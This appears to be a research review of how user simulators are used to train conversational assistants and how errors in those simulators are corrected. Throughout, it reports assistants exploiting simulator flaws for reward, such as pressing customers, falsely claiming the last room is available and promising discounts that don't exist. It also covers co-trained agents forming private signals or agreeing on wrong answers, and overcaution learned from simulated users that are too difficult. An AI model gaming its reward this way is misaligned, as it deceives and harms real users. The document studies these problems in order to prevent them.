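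The researchers then fine-tuned a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model on successful customer-service conversations. One version learned only from conversations with the default simulator, and the other from an equally large mixture that included the evolved personas. In 239 chats with 36 people, the results were:

| Measure | Default simulator only | With evolved personas |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 29.5% | 36.4% |
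| Unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Turns per chat | 13.5 | 15.2 |

This evidence is encouraging but limited. With about 120 chats per agent, the 6.9-point difference in completed tasks has a margin of error of about 12 points, although the odds of success were about twice as high in a comparison that accounted for differences between tasks. A language model also suggested directions and behaviour to the participants during the chats, so they weren't acting entirely on their own. The agents imitated successful conversations instead of searching for reward, which gave them less opportunity to exploit a simulator. The study is therefore stronger evidence about the value of varied practice than about preventing exploitation.

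*Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) takes descriptions of users' behaviour from real conversations instead. In a test on 700 conversations, GPT-5.4 mini played the users. Adding a behaviour description to the task description brought the simulated users closer to the range of real users' behaviour, whichever method was used to write the behaviour description. However, a description based on a whole conversation may partly reflect what the original assistant did, which is the weakness Tennenholtz and colleagues found in labelled simulators.

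### When simulated users are too difficult

The agent trained with evolved personas took more turns but made fewer unwanted changes, so the extra turns may have been useful checks. However, training can make an assistant overcautious if the simulated users are more difficult than real ones.

Suppose a final "Are you sure?" lowers the booking assistant's success rate by 2 points with every customer, because a few leave, but also adds 20 points with customers who keep changing their minds. The question raises average success only if such customers make up more than 10% of the total. If they make up 30% of simulated customers, it adds 4 points in simulation, and the assistant learns to ask it every time. If they make up only 5% of real customers, asking it every time lowers success with real customers by 1 point.

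To avoid this, a developer needs to set how often each difficulty occurs. Swapping simulators is a clumsy way to do that because, as *Not Every User Says It All* notes, it changes several properties of the conversation at once. The paper's main experiments therefore keep one simulator and directly control how much of the user's information reaches the agent. A developer with recordings of real customers could set that amount to match what those customers reveal.

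### Private conventions

Co-training also risks teaching the assistant and the simulated user signals that real users would not understand. For example, an assistant and a simulated customer that are both rewarded for completed bookings could learn that "Noted." means "accept the next offer", and both would score well. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) describes a real case from the cooperative card game Hanabi, where agents trained together used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable.

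Carroll and colleagues explain why training without people works better in competitive games such as Go than in cooperative ones. If an agent prepares for a perfect opponent and a person makes a mistake, the agent does better than expected. In a cooperative game, the same mistake can make the agent's plan fail. In one of their examples, an agent chooses a move that would earn 8 points if its partner also played perfectly, but the person chooses differently and they get only 1 point.

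They tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it. There were five kitchen layouts and three main ways of training:

- Self-play: an agent learned by playing with itself.
- Population: several agents learned by playing with each other, and altered copies of the best replaced the worst.
- Human model: an agent learned with a model that imitated people. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people per layout and fitted this model to some of the recordings.

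The tests in simulation used a second human model, fitted to the rest of the recordings. The self-play and population agents did very well with their usual partners. With the second human model, they struggled even to match an agent that imitated people, while the agent trained with the first human model did better.

With real people, the agent trained with the human model again scored higher than the other two in most layouts, and significantly higher in some. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and the human model predicted these people's actions much less accurately, but even this crude model was useful. Carroll and colleagues got the best results by starting with self-play and gradually switching to the human model, which suggests that unrealistic partners can help early in training.

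The population didn't solve the problem because its members had learned from each other, not from people. Co-Training improved performance with people in Yu, Tomlin and colleagues' study, which suggests that it avoided the worst of this problem, perhaps because its simulators began as language models and already used ordinary language. Longer training could still move them away from ordinary language.

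Two later studies of *Overcooked* show that a training population needs to include partners with different preferences and conventions. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent trained with a population of partners that then played with a person who wanted to make only tomato soup. The agent ignored this preference and added onions, which made the soups worthless. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents CoMeDi, a method that deliberately trains an agent with partners who follow different conventions. The study tested four agents with 25 people in one layout. Only CoMeDi's agent scored higher than an expert human partner, who averaged 3.25. The participants followed several conventions, and CoMeDi had discovered more than one of them.

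Language models that train together can also develop shared errors. Khamis (2026), in *False Frontiers*, studied systems in which one model writes search questions and another answers them. As training continued, the two increasingly agreed on wrong answers, so the reward rose while the share of correct reference answers stagnated or fell. Khamis reduced this agreement by dividing the source documents into two groups and training a separate solver on each. Each solver scored only the questions written from the other group's documents. Agreement on wrong answers fell from 6.1% to 3.0% with a 4-billion-parameter model and from 8.8% to 3.7% with a 9-billion-parameter one. Having the same model check each question several times reduced it only to 5.7% and 7.2%, respectively.

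A developer could adapt this to conversation by splitting the recordings in two. Simulators fitted to one half would train alongside the assistant, and frozen simulators fitted to the other half would test it. A private signal such as "Noted." should then fail with the frozen simulators, which never learned it. But any gap in the recordings as a whole would still affect both sets.

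## Can the simulator be corrected as the assistant changes?

A developer can correct the simulator by having people talk to the current assistant and retraining the simulator on their replies. This can reveal errors that all the simulators share, because it doesn't depend on the simulators disagreeing. But each round needs new participants, and some of them will talk to an assistant that has just learned to exploit the simulator. Most recent work corrects the simulator only once, before the assistant trains, and then tests the assistant with other language models.

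### How far one set of recordings goes

A fine-tuned simulator can still work when the assistant changes. Meshi and Goldman (2026) tested this in *ConvApparel*, using more than 4,000 conversations about buying clothes. They secretly assigned each participant to either a helpful assistant or a deliberately bad one, which misread keywords and used a degraded search. They then fine-tuned a simulator only on conversations with the helpful assistant and had it talk to the bad one. The simulated shoppers became more frustrated and rejected more suggestions, as real shoppers had, while a prompted simulator stayed polite and patient.

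The bad assistant was unlike the ones in the training data, but nobody had trained it against the simulator. Reinforcement learning is a harder test because it steers the assistant toward replies that the simulator misjudges.

Dann and colleagues express the problem with a coverage constant $\kappa$, the smallest number for which no policy of interest takes any action in any state more than $\kappa$ times as often as it occurs in the data. Their upper limit on the sim-to-real gap is proportional to $\kappa$. If the recorded booking assistant pressed customers in 1% of turns and the new one presses them in every turn, $\kappa$ is at least 100. If the developer then adds an equal number of turns from the new assistant, pressing occurs in 50.5% of the combined data, and $\kappa$ can fall to about 2.

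### A loop borrowed from imitation learning

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell faced a similar problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). One of their programs learned to steer in a racing game by imitating a human expert. A program trained only on good driving has no example to follow once a mistake takes it to the edge of the track. Their method, DAgger, lets the program drive, collects the expert's correct action for the situations it reaches, and retrains it on all the data so far.

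In early rounds the expert can share the driving. As *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) describes it, the policy that acts in round $t$ is the mixture

$$\pi_t = \beta_t\,\pi^* + (1-\beta_t)\,\hat{\pi}_t$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert, $\hat{\pi}_t$ the learner, and $\beta_t$ the expert's share. Wang and colleagues note that errors in plain imitation can grow with the square of the horizon, while DAgger can reduce this to linear growth.

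With a user simulator, the simulator is the learner and real users are the experts:

1. Fit the simulator to all the recorded conversations.
2. Train the assistant with it.
3. Let some people talk to the new assistant, and record what they write.
4. Add these conversations to the recordings and return to step 1.

Suppose the simulator's estimate that pressing succeeds 85% of the time carries as much weight as 100 real reactions. The developer then records $m$ real reactions to pressing, 45% of them successful. The new estimate is

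$$\frac{100 \times 0.85 + 0.45\,m}{100 + m}$$

The simulator's estimate for pressing falls below the 72% for asking after 49 reactions, and training then favours asking. This small number is enough because the new assistant always presses, so every conversation provides evidence about the error. The assistant may next find another strategy that the simulator overrates, such as promising a discount that doesn't exist, which would require another round of correction.

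Keeping the old recordings also matters, because a simulator trained only on the latest conversations could no longer predict accurately how people react to being pressed, and the assistant could start pressing them again.

The loop differs from DAgger in that people write all the user's messages in step 3, so the simulator doesn't learn how to continue after an odd message of its own. To teach it that, people would have to take over conversations that the simulator had begun.

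The Deep Dyna-Q experiments come closest to testing this loop in dialogue, although they updated the user model after every real conversation rather than in rounds. Assistants trained with an updated user model ultimately performed much better than those trained with a frozen one.

### What each round costs

Computation costs less than collecting human conversations. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each simulator in under an hour on eight processors and trained each assistant in roughly four to eight hours on 32. Human conversations cost Dou and colleagues about $11 each, so a round of 1,000 would cost about $11,000. Kreyssig and colleagues objected to training with people because every new policy needs new users, and that objection applies to every round.

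Participants are also harmed. In the example, 49 customers hear a false claim about the last room, and about 12 fewer of them book successfully than if the assistant had asked about their constraints. In mental health support, a bad reply could do much more damage.

One way to limit the harm is to recruit paid contractors, as the clothing study did. Its participants had signed a consent form and knew the prototype might work badly. But a contractor pretending to shop may react to pressure differently from someone spending their own money, and the simulator would learn the contractor's reaction.

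A small round can also miss a rare group of users. If 2% of users reward harmful advice, as in one of Williams and colleagues' experiments, a random sample of 100 participants has a 13% chance of including none of them.

### Calibrating the simulator once

Wang and colleagues compared a prompted simulator with one they had first fine-tuned, a step they call calibration. The assistant was a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, and both simulators used a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion. One task was the mathematics tutoring described earlier, in which the simulated student knows the solution and only the assistant's final answer counts. In the other, the simulated user wants a document edited and knows the target text but gives vague instructions. The reward for this task is BLEU, which measures word overlap between the final document and the target.

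Although the paper presents calibration as matching human behaviour, the fine-tuning data came from a much larger Qwen3 model playing the user. That model also played the user and judged the answers in the tests. The ± figures give the spread over three test runs:

| Training | Editing (BLEU) | Tutoring (correct answers) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 ± 1.5 | 82.3% ± 0.6 |
| Recorded conversations | 33.8 ± 1.8 | 85.0% ± 0.0 |
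| Prompted simulator | 26.1 ± 1.2 | 89.3% ± 3.4 |
| Calibrated simulator | 34.6 ± 1.0 | 91.5% ± 1.3 |

In tutoring, calibration beat the prompted simulator by 2.2 points, which is within the spread. In editing, training with the prompted simulator made the assistant worse, and its average output grew from about 2,500 tokens to 4,000. The assistant may have learned to exploit the simulator, which had access to the target text. An assistant that learned to draw out that text would do badly with a user who revealed less. But the calibrated simulator had learned to imitate the test user, which gave its assistant an advantage unrelated to how well it would work with people.

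Wang and colleagues say that prompted simulators accept wrong answers and give away solutions too early. They illustrate the first problem with the hypothetical flawed edit described earlier, and they include no transcript of a prompted simulator doing either.

The transcripts they do include show a different problem, in the simulator used for testing. In one, the untrained tutor misreads the expression $\sqrt{\sqrt{x^2-16}-3}$, and the student points out that the 3 is outside the inner root. In another, the student tells the tutor that $(-3)^{-2}$ is a valid expression equal to $1/9$. A student who needed help with these problems probably wouldn't catch these errors, but the simulator had the solution.

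The higher accuracy is also weak evidence of better teaching. Wang and colleagues examined 29 problems that only the assistant trained with the calibrated simulator got right. In 62% of them, the main improvement was that the assistant solved the problem directly, in fewer turns.

The calibrated simulator stayed frozen while the assistant trained. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may not prepare a simulator for the unfamiliar conversations that a quickly changing assistant produces.

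### MIMESIS: a better simulator, still frozen

Phan and colleagues used more human data to build their simulator, MIMESIS. They first trained it to predict users' messages. Next, they used people's own reports of their reasons and reactions to train it to write a private thought before each message. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on many simulation tasks at once, including the 13 awkward habits.

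The simulator practises the habits by playing customers who talk to a frozen support agent. The reward depends on whether the habit appears, whether it is well timed, how natural it seems, and whether the customer stays consistent with the scenario. A penalty for describing the habit instead of showing it keeps the simulator from earning the reward that way.

Phan and colleagues then froze the 9-billion-parameter version and compared it with GPT-5.5 as a training partner, using the same learning algorithm. The first column of figures shows average scores over eight environments, three of which the agents had not trained in. The other two show how many points MIMESIS added, and how many more came from an extra training method called coaching:

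| User in the test | Score after training with GPT-5.5 | Gain from MIMESIS | Further gain from coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 26.85 | +4.25 | +1.29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.75 | +1.46 | +2.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26.53 | +3.20 | +1.24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.33 | +4.55 | +0.21 |
| Kimi K3 | 24.51 | +3.70 | +1.71 |
| Ditto-8B | 27.59 | +2.17 | +2.32 |
| Osim-8B | 25.68 | +3.59 | +0.45 |
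| HumanLM-8B | 26.96 | +3.71 | +1.86 |
| Sotopia-7B | 24.72 | +4.28 | +2.35 |

The last four are purpose-built user simulators. To coach the agent, another model reads the simulated user's private thought and next message, then writes a note on how the agent's reply could have been better. Training gives more weight to the words the agent would have been more likely to write if it had seen the note. After training, the agent works without notes.

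The gain from MIMESIS ranges from 1.46 to 4.55 points and appears with every test user, so it is unlikely to come from a quirk of one model. But all nine test users are language models, so these scores don't measure how the agents would do with people. Coaching makes the agent depend on the simulator's thoughts as well as its messages. If those thoughts express delight at a false claim, the coaching note may recommend more such claims.

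### Learning to tell simulated users from real ones

Adversarial correction trains the simulator to fool a discriminator that tries to tell simulated conversations from real ones. *Discriminative Deep Dyna-Q* uses a similar discriminator, but only to filter out unrealistic conversations. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial correction to simulate users of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. It cites earlier adversarial work, including simulators that Keizer and colleagues developed in 2023 for training dialogue policies.

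Zhu and colleagues began with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 160,000 real sessions. Each round of *DIAL* then works as follows. The simulator produces new sessions, and the discriminator learns to separate them from real ones. After the user's $t$-th message, it estimates the probability $p_t$ that the session is real. The message's reward is the change in log-odds:

$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}$$

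A message that lowers the probability from 50% to 20% has a reward of −1.39. The simulator writes eight alternatives for the two messages with the lowest rewards in a session. Zhu and colleagues form pairs of alternatives, one with a positive reward and one with a negative reward, and train the simulator to prefer the positive one. The next round uses a new discriminator, trained only on the latest simulator's sessions.

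They avoided ordinary reinforcement learning here because a simulator trained against a fixed discriminator would eventually exploit the discriminator's errors. Collecting one batch of pairs per round limits how much the simulator can exploit them.

The table shows three rounds. The discriminator column gives the correlation between its verdict and the truth after ten turns, where 0 is guessing. Human judges saw a real and a simulated session side by side and picked the real one. The last column compares how often 14 versions of the chatbot made mistakes with simulated and with real users:

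| Simulator | Discriminator | Human judges correct | Correlation with real failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 0.80 | 67% | 0.53 |
| After round 1 | 0.58 | 64% | 0.69 |
| After round 2 | 0.51 | 56% | 0.82 |
| After round 3 | 0.34 | 55% | 0.78 |

The judges saw only 100 pairs for each simulator, so the fall from 67% to 55% could be chance. The last column is more useful to a developer. Before the adversarial rounds, the fine-tuned simulator predicted failure rates no better than a prompted Llama model, whose correlation was 0.63.

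Zhu and colleagues did not train an assistant with the simulator. Doing so would expose a limit of the method, because the discriminator needs real conversations with the same assistant the simulator talks to. If the real conversations involve the old assistant and the simulated ones involve the new assistant, the discriminator can tell them apart by the assistant's replies, and its scores become a poor measure of how realistic the simulated user is. Adversarial correction therefore makes better use of human data but still requires new human conversations as the assistant changes.

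### Looking for the errors that matter

*DIAL* rewards any change that makes the simulated user harder to recognize as simulated, even if the change doesn't affect the assistant. Dann and colleagues instead target errors that a policy could exploit.

Their method also uses a critic. For each state and action, the critic finds the function that best separates real next states from simulated ones, with a limit on how quickly the function can change between similar states. The largest difference between the function's average over real next states and its average over simulated ones is the Wasserstein distance $W(s,a)$, which measures how far the simulated outcomes would have to move to match the real ones. In the booking example, if accepting and refusing are one unit apart, $W$ is 0.40 for pressing and 0.02 for asking.

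A second policy then acts in the real environment with $W$ as its reward, so it learns to seek out the simulator's errors. Dann and colleagues prove that

$$\max_{\pi}\left|J(\pi)-\hat{J}(\pi)\right| \le \gamma L\,\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\,W(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $L$ limits how much the expected future reward can change when the state moves by one unit. If even a policy that looks for errors can't collect many, no policy can gain much by exploiting the simulator. The data that this policy collects go into the next version of the simulator.

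On five simulated control tasks, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 in the regions that matter most, such as where a robot's foot hits the ground. On the pendulum task, error in those regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076.

Dann and colleagues also trained policies entirely inside the finished simulators, with no uncertainty penalty. On four tasks, these policies came close to the best possible real score. Policies trained in a conventional simulator failed on three of the four. That simulator had used as much real data, but the data was collected by a policy that sought ordinary reward.

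This is strong evidence that the choice of data matters, but each simulator used a million real steps. At five turns per conversation, that would be 200,000 conversations, which would cost about $2.2 million at $11 each. It is also troubling to use the error-seeking policy with real people. It has no incentive to help them, and it would pressure customers because the simulator predicts their reactions badly. A developer would have to restrict it to replies that are safe to try.

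### Simulators that also rate the assistant

Real users don't always say what they think of a reply, so Naous and colleagues train their simulators to write a private evaluation before each message. It includes a thought, a rating from 1 to 5, a judgment of whether the assistant followed the instruction, the type of reaction, and brief feedback. In one example, the simulated user writes only "try something different" in the message, but in the evaluation rates the reply 2 out of 5 and notes that the assistant misunderstood the set-up.

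The trained simulators' ratings add information after every reply and remove the need for a separate judge. They also agree somewhat better with people's ratings than those of prompted models do. On Dou and colleagues' 909 conversations, the rank correlation with participants' own ratings was 0.38–0.40 for the trained simulators and 0.24–0.34 for prompted models of the same sizes.

The benefit to the assistant was small. All the trained assistants met between 39.8% and 41.4% of WildBench's checklist items, compared with 28.8% for the untrained one. The assistant trained with the simulator's own ratings did best, but it led the one trained with the same simulator and a separate judge by only 0.4 points, less than the variation between test runs.

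Built-in ratings give the assistant a second thing to exploit. A phrase that wins over the simulated customer can raise the reward immediately, even if the customer never books, whereas with a separate judge the phrase must lead to something that the judge rewards. The same network produces the customer's message and the rating, so one misunderstanding can distort both. Naous and colleagues did not test whether their assistants exploited the ratings.

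The evaluations may make a simulator too lenient. Simulators that wrote them matched the timing of real users' criticism slightly less well than simulators fine-tuned only on messages, mostly because they more often failed to complain when real users did.

The correction loop also fixes the simulator's ratings less well than its messages. WildChat contains no ratings, so Naous and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer 238,636 evaluations from the conversations. If a developer does the same after each round, people's new messages correct the simulated ones, but the ratings still depend on what Gemini infers. Correcting the ratings would require asking participants what they thought of each reply.

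### Collecting new data or penalizing uncertainty

An uncertainty penalty needs no new participants, but it can rule out good replies that the old recordings barely cover, such as suggesting a cheaper hotel. With the correction loop, the developer can test that suggestion in conversations with people. About 300 conversations with each strategy would give an 80% chance of detecting that suggesting succeeds more often than asking (80% of the time against 70%).

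A few dozen real customers would also reveal an error that the penalty misses because all five simulators share it. Neither method removes the reward for falsely confirming a booking if the score is the customer's rating.

During training, a developer can subtract the measure of disagreement from the reward to keep the assistant away from uncertain replies. Between rounds, the developer can use the same measure to choose which of those replies to try with people first. Once the simulator has learned from people's reactions, the disagreement should shrink, and the penalty should no longer rule out the cheaper hotel.
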